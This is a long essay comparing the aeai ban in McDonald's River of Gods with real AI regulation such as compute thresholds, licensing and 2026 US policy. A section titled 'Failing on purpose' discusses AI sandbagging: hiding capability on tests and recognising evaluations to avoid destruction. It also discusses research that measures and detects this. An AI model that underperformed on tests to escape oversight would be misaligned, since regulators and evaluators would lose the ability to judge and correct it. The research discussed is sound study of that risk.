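# The Hamilton Acts and Krishna Cops in Ian McDonald's River of Gods as a model of AI regulation

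## The novel, its law and the people who cite it

*River of Gods* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Ian McDonald, first published by Simon & Schuster in 2004. It is set around 15 August 2047, the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence, in an India that has split into about a dozen states. Artificial intelligences, which McDonald spells "aeais", do much of the work in these states. Laws called the Hamilton Acts ban the most intelligent aeais, and police called Krishna Cops enforce them. Together they form a small but fairly complete system of AI regulation, which McDonald invented when no government had one.

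### India in 2047

The two states that matter for the law are Bharat, with its capital at Varanasi on the Ganges, and Awadh, with its capital at Delhi. They are close to war over water. The novel's opening chapter, available on Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* page, describes a river that has shrunk after three years without a monsoon, with a new Awadhi dam upstream holding back much of what remains. The dispute matters for AI policy because neighbours close to war are unlikely to agree on a common rule, and an aeai outlawed in one state may find shelter in the other.

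McDonald shows ordinary aeais most closely in a companion story, "The Little Goddess", which appears in full in Macmillan's *The Year's Best Science Fiction*. People wear a hand computer called a "palmer", and its aeai answers whatever they ask. Other aeais watch the weather from orbit, keep accounts, plan weddings, direct air traffic and cast horoscopes. Most are narrow tools. One character says an astrology aeai knows about horoscopes and nothing else.

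The most popular aeais are actors. They play the leading roles in *Town and Country*, a soap opera with a huge following in both states, and have public lives as celebrities off screen. The programme earns Bharat a lot of money abroad, which gives its government a strong reason to regulate aeais leniently.

Mr. Nandha, one of the novel's main characters, is a Krishna Cop in Varanasi who tracks down and destroys aeais that exceed the legal level, which the police call "excommunication". As his marriage fails, he throws himself into the pursuit of a Generation Three aeai, the highest level on McDonald's scale. Mark Teppo, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, puts the Generation Threes at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline and describes them as minds spread over a worldwide network, with many nodes acting together. Several have taken refuge in Bharat's data-havens, which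 store and run software that other countries would not tolerate. One of these, which the police are hunting, turns out to be the nightly soap opera *Town and Country*. The programme and its whole cast are parts of a single superintelligent aeai, which has been using the show to learn how human beings make stories of their lives.

The Hamilton Acts ban every aeai above a set level of intelligence. The United States presses other countries to adopt the ban, and some adopt it in full, some in part and some not at all. In the states that adopt some version of it, Krishna Cops seek out and destroy the banned aeais and pursue the people who keep or carry them.

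### Where the details come from

*River of Gods* is the source for Mr. Nandha, the Generation Threes and the view from Bharat. Two later stories, both first published in *Asimov's Science Fiction*, show the same period from Awadh. Only these stories show a government signing the law.

"The Little Goddess" (2005) is the more useful of the two for a student of regulation. Its narrator is a Nepalese girl whom priests chose in early childhood as the Kumari, a living goddess. She lost that status at twelve, when she bled. She ends up in Delhi, where she meets Ashok, a dataraja who breeds and trades aeais and keeps them in what he calls stables. When Awadh moves towards ratifying the Hamilton Acts, Ashok's stock is about to become contraband, so he pays surgeons to put processors in the girl's skull so that she can carry it into Bharat. The story covers the parliamentary vote in Delhi, the accompanying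 trade deal, Bharat's compromise of a ban plus licences, and the police checks at airports and railway stations. The reader learns all this from a frightened teenager and a boastful smuggler, neither of them a lawyer. McDonald never quotes the Acts in the story, and some of what his characters report about them is rumour.

In "The Djinn's Wife" (2006), Esha, a Delhi dancer, marries an aeai called AJ Rao, a diplomat who also plays a part in *Town and Country*. He becomes an outlaw overnight when Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts. Locus reported that the story won the Hugo, a major science fiction award, for best novelette. *Cyberabad Days* (2009) collects it with "The Little Goddess" and five other stories set in the same India. A reader on LibraryCat's page for the collection suggests reading "The Little Goddess" as a prologue to the novel, and warns that "The Djinn's Wife" gives away some of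 the novel's surprises.

The novel won the British Science Fiction Association's award for 2004 and reached the Hugo and Arthur C. Clarke shortlists. An American edition followed in 2006. In March 2020 the publisher Gollancz added the book to its SF Masterworks series. The announcement by McDonald's agents, Zeno Agency's *Ian McDonald’s RIVER OF GODS is a now a SF Masterwork!*, includes extracts from six admiring press reviews. The critics praise the novel's India, its ambition and its inventiveness, but none of the extracts mentions the ban on aeais.

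### Three terms from AI policy

Comparing this invented law with real ones requires three terms. The first, a *capability threshold*, is a rule that applies once an AI system can do certain things, such as guide an untrained person through making a dangerous weapon. Somebody has to test the system to find out whether the rule applies, and a poor test can give the wrong answer.

A *compute threshold* is a rule that applies once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. The regulator needs a count of arithmetical operations, which the developer can estimate before training begins. But the count is an indirect guide to what the model can do, because two models trained with equal computation may differ a good deal in ability.

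*Licensing* means that people need an authority's permission before they carry on an activity, such as running a pharmacy or a nuclear power station. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which people may do as they like until they break a rule.

The Hamilton Acts set a capability threshold and ban aeais above it. An aeai's level depends on how well it can pass for a human being, which is roughly what the Turing test measures (a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's). Nobody in "The Little Goddess" asks how much computation went into building an aeai. Bharat's version of the law also requires licensing for aeais that fall below its ban.

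### What commentators have made of the law

Most people who have written about the regime are book reviewers, and most of them mention it to explain the plot. The earliest examples date from 2006. In *River of Gods*, a hostile review, Yee (2006) says of the regime only that artificial intelligences "are controlled by treaty". Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald’s River of Gods* gives more detail, describing strict American limits and a threat of trade sanctions against countries that do not adopt them. A decade later, in *What’ll India look like in 2047?*, a column for the Indian technology site FactorDaily, Shenoy (2016) called the rules the "Hamilton Laws" and compared the Krishna Cops to the android hunters of the film *Blade Runner*. Shenoy also picked out the book's line that an aeai clever enough to pass a Turing test is clever enough to fail it on purpose. The column presents the line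 as a teaser for the novel and does not discuss what it would mean for a real test.

*Happy Birthday, India!*, an undated note on the novel from Irenees, a French-based documentation site on peace, is also a plot summary. Irenees files it in a dossier on human rights in India, but the note describes the Hamilton Acts as a limit on the "sentience" of artificial intelligence without discussing whose rights such a limit might affect. It is also not quite an independent reading, since one long sentence of praise matches, almost word for word, a review in *The Hindu* that McDonald's agents quote.

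These writers disagree about what kind of law it is. Yee calls it a treaty, while Grant (2006), in *A journey into India's future*, a BookPage review, describes it as a United Nations decree. "The Little Goddess" fits Yee's word better. The United Nations plays no part in that story; Awadh's parliament votes on whether to ratify what one news bulletin calls the Hamilton Accords, and the American ambassador is ready to announce the reward. The reasons given for the ban also vary. Grant writes that the US government fears aeais will outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity, which is close to the case people make today for limits on advanced AI. In the story, Ashok sees the American position as more religious, an objection to machines as a mockery of the human soul. He stands to lose a fortune and may be caricaturing the other side. Still, a ban based on the soul would not need the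 same threshold as one based on the risk of catastrophe.

Three of the critics go beyond description, but their arguments are literary interpretations. Grant suggests that the high-level aeais "can be seen as symbols for any discriminated group". On this reading, the Acts are a kind of persecution. This is a straightforward comment on prejudice between people, but it would apply to AI regulation only if real systems had interests that a ban could harm, and Grant does not argue that they do.

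A June 2006 post on the blog of Vector, the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association, treats the law as fate. As soon as Awadh signs the Acts, Esha's husband becomes a rogue and the little goddess a fugitive, whatever either of them has done. According to the post, both stories express the idea that people have free will but no free choice. That is a fair account of how the Acts affect the characters, but it doesn't address whether Awadh was wise to sign them.

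Monsen (2007) reviewed *River of Gods* for *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society. Monsen does not object to a state that destroys software and jails its owners, though one might expect a reviewer in a libertarian newsletter to do so. Monsen mentions a policeman bent on eradicating any AI that shows signs of intelligence, but does not name the Acts. The review's main complaint is that characters keep insisting the aeais are not human and will not think like humans, yet the aeais behave like people or like the gods of mythology. If the aeais evade the law for recognisably human reasons, their conduct is a poor guide to how a real AI system would respond to a prohibition.

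Nobody in this group draws a lesson for policy. A brief web search in December 2026 found no policy papers, essays or forum posts that use the Hamilton Acts as a model of regulation. The search did not go deep into academic criticism, and a stray example may well exist, but there is no sign of a body of work on the subject. People interested in AI law have, on the whole, not noticed McDonald's detailed fictional regime.

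### The Turing Police

Writers on AI policy who want a fictional police force tend to choose one older than the Krishna Cops, the Turing Police of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), who are agents of the Turing Registry. *Turing Police*, a page in the study guide LitCharts, defines them as an international agency that watches artificial intelligences and keeps them from growing too powerful or self-aware. They arrest Gibson's hero, the hacker Case, for conspiring "to augment an artificial intelligence".

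ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws* presents the Registry as a forecast of the legal questions now facing societies. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, an unsigned and undated blog post written after ChatGPT's release, proposes a real global task force called the Turing Police. It lists the difficulties in general terms (constant monitoring, protection against cyberattack, who would watch the watchers) but doesn't work out any of them, so it is evidence of little beyond the idea's appeal.

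Mark Pesce argues more specifically in *Turing Police* that the Registry is coming into being through the 2026 export controls on Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and the AI governance proposals that the G7 group of rich democracies discussed that June. Pesce predicts that regulators will end up with three tiers of AI, which the essay calls unregulated, regulated and restricted. Pesce also expects the boundaries to fail, because users can lift a model above its tier by combining it with other models or by wrapping it in a "harness", the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks. Pesce takes the name from Gibson, but tiers with a ban at the top are closer to the system in McDonald's Bharat.

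The two fictional regimes differ in what makes an AI illegal and how the police can destroy it, and both differences matter for the comparison with real law. Gibson's police allow an AI to be very capable, but they will wipe it once it starts working out how to make itself smarter. According to one character, every AI has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead for this purpose. In McDonald's novel, an aeai above the permitted level is illegal however it got there, even if it has sat unchanged in a dataraja's stable for years. It carries no built-in device for its own destruction, so a Krishna Cop first has to find it.

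The Turing Police are a single international body, while Krishna Cops work for particular states. Those states have signed different agreements, sometimes more because of trade than because of machines. An aeai that is contraband in Delhi can be eligible for a licence in Varanasi, a few hours away by train, and Ashok's whole business in "The Little Goddess" comes to depend on that journey.

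## Where the law draws the line, and how an AI could hide from it

The central rule of the Hamilton Acts bans any aeai above a certain level, but published accounts disagree on what that level is.

### Which level the Acts ban

Some summaries of *River of Gods* say the law bans any aeai above Level 2.5. Vector puts the limit at 2.8, and describes a 2.8 as an aeai that people cannot tell from a human 95 percent of the time. Shenoy's column puts it at Level 3, which it treats as the level where an aeai can pass the Turing test. None of these sources quotes a passage from McDonald in support.

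Shenoy's figure cannot be quite right as worded, because a law that banned only aeais above Level 3 would leave Generation Threes legal. According to the Strange Horizons review, the "Gen Three" that Mr. Nandha pursues is an outlaw. Shenoy may have meant that aeais must stay below Level 3.

McDonald's *The Little Goddess* gives a figure for each state, but Bharat's is much firmer than Awadh's. The narrator, who by this point knows the politics as well as Ashok does, reports as fact that Bharat bans every aeai over 2.8 and licenses the rest. Bharat chose its own line because of trade and television. For Awadh she has only forecasts. Opinion columns convince her that Awadh will outlaw anything "more intelligent than a langur monkey", which sounds like a columnist's exaggeration. Ashok later tells her that "word is, everything above level 2.5", but this is gossip, and no character gives a figure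 after parliament has voted.

So the 2.8 limit is well established for Bharat, and 2.5 is a reasonable guess for Awadh. However, Vector's post, which covers both Awadh stories, gives 2.8 as the limit Awadh signed. That number may come from "The Djinn's Wife". If so, either Awadh settled on a looser limit than the rumours suggested or McDonald didn't keep careful track.

The meaning of a level is no clearer. Ashok says that a 2.8 can pass as human 99 percent of the time, while Vector gives 95 percent. The gap shows how hard the law would be to apply. Suppose that each percentage is the chance of fooling an inspector in one conversation, and that the inspector holds twenty separate conversations with the aeai. At 95 percent, the aeai fools the inspector all twenty times with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent, the probability is about 82 percent. If the aeai passed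 all twenty times, the inspector would still not know which kind it was, and would need a few hundred conversations to tell the two apart with confidence. McDonald's smugglers deal in 2.75s and 2.85s. In Bharat that tenth of a level separates a licensed product from a condemned one, and nobody in the story explains how anyone measures it.

### The astrology program

The first aeai that Ashok loads into the girl's head draws up Hindu birth charts. He calls it a rudimentary Level 2.6, "not very smart, really". The program would be illegal under a ban above Level 2.5, but its owner would need only a licence if the ban started above 2.8.

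A ban on a horoscope program would not obviously protect anyone. When the girl asks it who it is, it cannot answer, and she concludes that it has no mind of its own. This is odd for an aeai rated only 0.2 below those that nearly always pass for people. Perhaps the scale is very steep near the top, or measures something besides conversation, such as the software's complexity. Ashok may also be playing the program down because he is talking to a frightened teenager who collapsed when he switched it on.

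Taken at face value, though, the example exposes a weakness in any law that ranks AI systems on a single scale of intelligence. The harm a system can do depends on its abilities and where it is used. On her last run the girl carries five aeais: a medic, a nutritionist, an architectural renderer, a biochip designer and an engineer. McDonald gives no levels for them. On a bus in Nepal, the medic and the nutritionist diagnose a baby with coeliac disease, and the mother learns to stop feeding her bread. A regulator might reasonably leave those two alone and still want to know what the biochip designer was working on, but the Acts would treat all five identically if they had the same level.

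A limit on general intelligence may also permit specialised tools that are dangerous. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) criticise the leading AI companies for concentrating on the advanced capabilities of their largest models, and warn that smaller, specialised tools may also do significant harm. A low-level aeai that designed pathogens would be legal under a ban set at Level 2.5.

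One remedy is to rate AI systems on several scales. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers of access based on their capability, their autonomy, the stakes in the field where they are used, and their purpose and safety record. The astrology program would do well on most of these, because it acts only when someone consults it and the stakes of a bad horoscope are usually low.

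But the proposal assigns each system to the highest tier that any one of the four measures indicates, and a harmless purpose cannot lower it. If a regulator used McDonald's levels to measure capability, the 2.6 might still be restricted. The extra measures help only if the capability measure includes tests for dangerous abilities. Toh and Jain want such tests, covering biological, chemical and cyber risks among others, to count most at the boundary of the top tier.

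### Failing on purpose

All of this assumes that a test can show what an aeai can do. But an aeai could fail on purpose, as the novel's line about the Turing test suggests. Shenoy identifies the speaker as an aeai, the leading soap actor in Bharat, talking to a journalist, Najia Askarzadah, who misses the significance of the remark. The actor is part of the superintelligence that the police are hunting because he belongs to the cast of *Town and Country*.

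The Turing test suits a machine whose makers want it to pass. Under the Hamilton Acts, the Krishna Cops go after an AI that passes, so the incentive is to fail, which any program can do by talking nonsense.

However, the actor's argument requires the aeai to have more than intelligence. It must know that it is being tested and that passing leads to its destruction, and it must want to avoid being destroyed. It must also fail convincingly, by making the mistakes a duller aeai would make. The ability to pass doesn't guarantee all this, though the actor speaks as if it did.

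An inspector could hide the test inside ordinary work, so that an aeai soap actor took it for another scene. An owner could keep an aeai ignorant of the Acts. The weakest premise is that an aeai would want to avoid destruction, because it could be skilled at conversation without wanting to go on existing. An aeai that did its best on every question would pass the test and be destroyed.

A good reply to this last objection is that an aeai with almost any long-term aim has a reason to avoid destruction, because it cannot pursue the aim afterwards. The mind behind *Town and Country*, for example, cannot finish its study of human stories if Mr. Nandha finds it. The reply is weak when applied to the astrology program, which has no evident aim beyond the next chart.

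A test can also underrate an AI that has no motive to hide its ability. AI researchers call hiding ability in a test *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) mentions that bad actors may train a model to do it, and that a clumsy attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may cause it by accident. A dataraja with a fortune invested in 2.85s has a strong reason to train them to pass as 2.7s, whatever the aeais themselves may want.

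### Whether present-day models could do it

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on one of the actor's premises, the ability to recognise a test. It tested twelve language models on 746 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, most of them asking in different words whether it came from a test. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The study then measured how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen one from ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

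The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. These models are no longer the latest, and if the trend has held, their successors score higher.

The figures are probably an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because they were asked outright, and a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, though a model that hid its other abilities might hide this one too. Writing style may also have helped the models tell tests from ordinary use. Every judge found transcripts written by one of Anthropic's Claude models the most lifelike, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores for ordinary use.

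The study measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. This suggests that recognising a test can affect what a model does, but it isn't evidence that a model wants to escape the consequences of a test.

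*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports some success at detecting deliberate failure by reading a model's internal state instead of its answers. One model in the experiments was trained to hide what it knew on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The internal measure of recognition was 0.85 on questions where the model hid its knowledge and 0.30 on material it did not know. The method also worked, with a score of 0.93, on a model that other researchers had built to withhold its abilities unless the user supplied a password.

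The researchers then tested whether the measure could tell concealment from ignorance by trying it on models from which they had removed knowledge. In one such model the score fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown material. This is encouraging for examiners, but the models had been trained or modified for the purpose, and some were small. A superintelligence that hid of its own accord would be harder to test. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an inspector who can only talk to the model could not use it.

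Psychologists long ago faced a version of this problem with patients who stood to gain from appearing impaired. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes their solution, a test with two possible answers to each question. A person who knows nothing will get about half right. A score of thirty out of a hundred is very unlikely to be bad luck, and suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

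The trick does not transfer neatly to language models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model, favoured certain positions on the list when told to underperform, rather than avoiding the right answers. It chose option E or F in 58 percent of its responses. An examiner could notice that pattern, but a more capable model might not leave one so obvious.

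### Counting computation instead

A regulator can avoid the actor's problem by measuring something that does not depend on the AI's cooperation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set the line ten times higher, at 10^26, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about twenty models appeared to be over the European line and none was known to be over the American one.

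For a typical language model, a common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European line. Nothing the finished model says can change that total, even if it pretends to be less capable than it is.

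*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes other advantages of counting computation. Developers can estimate it early and so learn which rules will apply, and there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it. Data-centre operators may also be able to check the figure. Without such a check, the regulator has to rely on the developer's word, and a dataraja who would lie about an AI's level would lie about its computation too.

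But the count of training operations is only a rough measure of ability. Better training methods get more out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Developers can also build a model from an existing one, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate can cut the training computation by up to nine-tenths. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations might then need only 10^25.

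The amount of computation a model uses while answering matters too. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising it by a factor of a hundred to a thousand can usually make up for training with a hundredth of the computation. Neither the European nor the American threshold included computation used while answering. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for these savings in training, which would make the rule more accurate but somewhat less simple.

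Under their own frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind must each tighten security and release controls when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Raman and colleagues found that in early 2025 all three frameworks covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to act on its own, and that some also covered persuasion or deception. The companies have since revised the documents. None of these categories depends on whether a model can pass for a person. The biochip designer might cross one of the thresholds, but the astrology program would not. The companies have to test for these abilities, though, and a model that recognised the test could in principle underperform.

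Mistakes under any of these real rules also have less drastic consequences than mistakes under the Hamilton Acts. If a harmless model falls on the wrong side of the European line, its developer has to evaluate it, report incidents and do security work, whereas in Varanasi the model would be destroyed. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators who use a compute threshold should treat it as an easily applied first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. That is sensible when an examination follows, but a threshold would be a bad basis for excommunication.

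The two measures have different weaknesses, so an inspector can check one against the other. A model that took an enormous amount of computation to train but performs like a small one may just be a bad model, but it should be investigated further. In *Town and Country*, each cast member might seem to be a legal aeai when tested alone. The computing behind the whole programme would be harder to explain, if the inspector could find it all on a worldwide network.

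## How states adopt the law: trade pressure, bans and licences

The Hamilton Acts spread from state to state through trade deals. Each government in McDonald's India decides how much of the ban to accept, based more on water, tariffs and television than on any danger from aeais.

### Awadh's bargain

"The Little Goddess", in Macmillan's anthology, follows Awadh's decision on the Hamilton Acts from the first rumours to the day of the vote. Ashok is sure when the narrator meets him that Awadh will never ratify them. The country depends on software, and he boasts that a single district of Delhi has more graduates than California. He adds that the Americans themselves need Awadhi Level 2.8s, because nobody else is as good at quantum cryptography.

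After reading the opinion columns, the narrator comes to expect that Awadh will ratify the Hamilton Acts in exchange for "Favored Nation status" from the United States. In real trade law, a country with most-favoured-nation status faces tariffs no higher than those its partner charges other ordinary trading partners. The United States grants this status to nearly every country and has called it "normal trade relations" since 1998. If McDonald means the term in this sense, Awadh starts with worse trade terms than most countries, and the American reward would just remove that penalty.

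Awadh's government also hopes that outlawing aeais as complex as human beings will win American support for its dam on the Ganges, according to Wrong Questions' *The 2007 Hugo Award* (2007), a blog review that covers "The Djinn's Wife". Ashok eventually sees the threat to himself and asks the narrator whether parliament will listen to a family whose dam will secure the water supply for fifty years or to a man with a stable of Level 2.75s. His earlier forecast treated Awadh's economy as a single interest, but the deal benefits the dam builders and hurts the software firms.

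The two governments then announce a "Special Relationship" while the narrator is recovering from surgery. Krishna Cops are soon patrolling Delhi's main station, and rumours spread through the city that children's aeai toys are illegal, that American marines are on their way and that the dollar will replace the rupee. The narrator hears only on the morning of her last journey that parliament will vote at ten o'clock. The prime minister and the American ambassador will announce the trade package at noon.

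That timetable suggests nobody expects parliament to refuse. The police are already at work before the vote, and McDonald doesn't explain what law they are enforcing. Trade pressure gets Awadh to sign, but gives its government no other reason to care about the rule. A state that bans aeais for the sake of a tariff may enforce the ban only as far as its trading partner checks. The story ends too soon after the vote to show whether Awadh does this.

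### Bharat's compromise

Bharat refuses to sign because its entertainment industry, worth billions of rupees, depends on aeais. Ashok says that a quarter of the country's foreign exchange comes from selling rights to *Town and Country*. But the government does not want to antagonise America, so it bans aeais above Level 2.8, licenses those below, and uses Krishna Cops in airports and railway stations to enforce the rules.

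"Licensing" describes only part of the regime. McDonald's characters describe the Acts as a ban. Bharat, which stayed outside the Acts, invented licensing, and it applies only to aeais that Bharat is willing to allow.

The story says very little about these licences. It names no office that issues them, and no character applies for one. This matters because licences vary widely in what they require. If Bharat gives one to every owner who fills in a form, it has little more than a register of aeais. If owners must first prove that an aeai is safe, many may never get a licence. The number of aeais suggests that owners only fill in a form. Taken literally, "everything else licensed" includes every wedding-planning and horoscope program in the country, and no ministry could examine them all closely.

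The compromise also fails to enforce its own limit. Bharat drew the line to spare the television industry, but the industry's most valuable programme turns out to be a Generation Three, well over that line. Nobody in government knew this when Bharat made the rule, and officials had little reason to look with a quarter of the country's foreign exchange at stake. Exempting an industry because it is valuable is understandable, but it tends to protect the largest systems, which a regulator would most want to examine.

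### Data havens

When one state bans aeais and its neighbour does not, the neighbour is the obvious place for owners to send them. Ashok, who owns a data-haven in Delhi, names Bharat as the fallback when he first meets the narrator.

How much legal protection Bharat offers depends on the aeai and on the limit Awadh chose. If Awadh's limit was 2.5, Ashok's 2.75s become eligible for a licence when they cross into Bharat. If it was 2.8, they were never illegal in Awadh, so he could have left them there.

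The Generation Threes in Bharat's data havens get no such protection, because they are far above 2.8 and as illegal there as in Awadh. They are safe only as long as the police fail to find them. The narrator compares the checks at Bharat's borders to holding back the Ganges with one's fingers.

A more lenient neighbouring state causes two problems. Some aeais move there and become legal, which defeats the stricter state's purpose but breaks no rule in the new one. Others move because the police there are less likely to catch them. A common threshold would remove the first problem but not the second, because two states with identical laws can still differ in how hard their police search for illegal aeais.

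### A.J. Rao and the problem of existing systems

When Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts, A.J. Rao, Esha's aeai husband in "The Djinn's Wife", becomes what Vector calls "an instant rogue", even though his abilities have not changed.

By then many people depend on him. Governments have used him to negotiate, a broadcaster has built storylines around him, and Esha has married him. According to Wrong Questions, Esha saw the marriage as a way out of the poverty she grew up in, and life with him became unlivable once she understood how inhuman he was. The marriage that the law breaks up is therefore already unhappy. Still, the law treats him, a public figure, the same as an aeai that a smuggler has just built in secret.

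Lawmakers who set a new threshold must decide what to do with systems that already exceed it. The simplest answer is to exempt them, which is fair to people who relied on the old rules. But an old system above the threshold is as dangerous as a new one, and developers who know when the rule takes effect will hurry to finish before then.

Another answer is a grace period. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply. That suits a company with a known address and a reputation to protect. Ashok, however, uses his months of warning to ship his stock abroad. A factory would be harder to smuggle out ahead of a new safety rule than software, which can leave the country on a train.

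The Hamilton Acts, at least as Rao's case presents them, allow neither. A sudden ban gives evaders less time, but it also leaves everyone who depends on a system no time to replace it. A government could reduce the harm by letting owners hand over an existing aeai for examination without fear of prosecution, though McDonald's characters never hear of such an offer.

### The tiers of *Taking control*

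The campaign group Control AI has made a real proposal with a similar structure. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) recommended a worldwide cap on the computation used to train any AI system. The paper is dated 2025, but Miotti wrote it for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023.

The proposal has two computing thresholds. Only a new international body called MAGIC could develop AI systems above the higher one, which Miotti would initially set at 10^24 operations. MAGIC would revise this threshold as training methods improved. Between the two thresholds, a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low before it built a system. MAGIC would impose no rules below the lower threshold, for which Miotti gives no figure.

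Unlike Miotti's proposal, Bharat's system regulates even low-level AIs and makes no exception for the most advanced ones. An astrology program needs a licence in Varanasi, whereas Miotti expects the vast majority of AI development to continue unaffected. Bharat destroys Generation Three AIs, but MAGIC could build the equivalent in a closed facility once its researchers and world leaders had strong evidence that they could do so safely.

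MAGIC's means of persuasion are closer to those in McDonald's novel. States that joined would get technical expertise, and those that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips. Miotti also mentions sanctions. The chip controls are better designed than the Hamilton bargain because a country without advanced chips would struggle to train a large model, whereas low tariffs do not affect whether Awadh can harbour an aeai. But the controls would work only because training currently takes a great deal of specialised hardware in a few large data centres. An embargo on chips would hardly hinder the nervous young smuggler in "The Little Goddess", who carries a couple of 2.85s on a hand computer. Even today, a cap on training would not stop someone from copying a finished model to another country.

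Miotti hoped that one major country would adopt a cap first, that governments would be considering a treaty six months after the summit, and that most of the major AI powers would have signed within a year. None of this happened. The summit's Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limit on computation. By the end of 2024, about twenty models appeared to be over the European threshold, each having used at least ten times the computation that the cap would allow.

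Those models make the cap harder to adopt now, for the same reason that Rao's case is hard. Miotti's rule forbids developing a system above the cap, but the paper does not say whether an existing one could stay in service. In 2023 that gap affected a few products. A government that adopted the same cap today would have to decide whether to withdraw systems that much of the public uses.

Slowing AI development by law is still being proposed, in a weaker form. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that a discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after eighteen months, giving companies far more warning than Rao had.

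### American practice in 2026

The United States has no law that requires a licence for an AI model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to thirty days before release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had launched one of them, Fable 5, for general use three days earlier. It restored both on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

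Lawfare's description fits the effect of these actions better than their legal form. A licensing law would make it an offence to release a model without permission. A company may still do so under the June order, but it risks the government using some other power to stop it. Few companies would want to take that risk after seeing what happened to Anthropic. There have been only two cases, but they involve two of the leading developers, whose competitors will have noticed.

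McDonald says that licences exist in Bharat but never shows anyone deciding on one. In Washington, officials have made decisions much like a licensing authority's, under an order that says there is no licence. A licensing statute can specify what an applicant has to prove, how long the authority may take and where to appeal, but a developer that complies with an informal request may have none of these protections.

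The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would explicitly require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer. Two other proposals, the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by early December.

Miotti wants the regulator to decide before a company trains a model, rather than when the company releases it. If approval is needed only for release, a company can build a dangerous system and use it internally without permission, and a thief could steal it in the meantime. But a regulator who waits until the model exists can test it instead of relying on a forecast of what it will be able to do.

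### The argument over prior approval

Miotti supports prior approval because it would make AI developers show that a model is safe, as nuclear regulators require of reactor operators. Under the safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves, development continued unless tests showed that a model was dangerous. Miotti argues that this is backwards, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them, and a mistake that causes extinction cannot be corrected.

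The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the falling cost of training would make licensing very hard to enforce, and that licences would concentrate the industry in a few companies. The first objection is weaker for the largest models, which still need enormous data centres. The second is harder to answer, because a new company may not survive a long approval process that an established one can afford.

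In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Two years later, he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Ashok similarly predicts that the Acts would mean "the end of the economy" in Awadh. Both men have money at stake, so their forecasts call for caution, though they may still be right. A country that acts alone in requiring strict approval may well lose business to one that doesn't, which is why Miotti wants a treaty.

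More fundamentally, a regulator needs a way to tell safe models from unsafe ones. Miotti suggests what a developer might have to show, for example that the system cannot deceive people of its own accord, or that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But Miotti also concedes that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. Until they do, a regulator must either refuse every application, which would turn the middle tier into a second ban, or approve models on the kind of evidence that Miotti criticises the companies for using.

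## How the Krishna Cops enforce the law, and how it is evaded

A Krishna Cop has to find an illegal aeai, catch whoever is keeping or carrying it, and destroy the aeai. In "The Little Goddess", the police are much better at catching people than at finding aeais.

### Search, pursuit and excommunication

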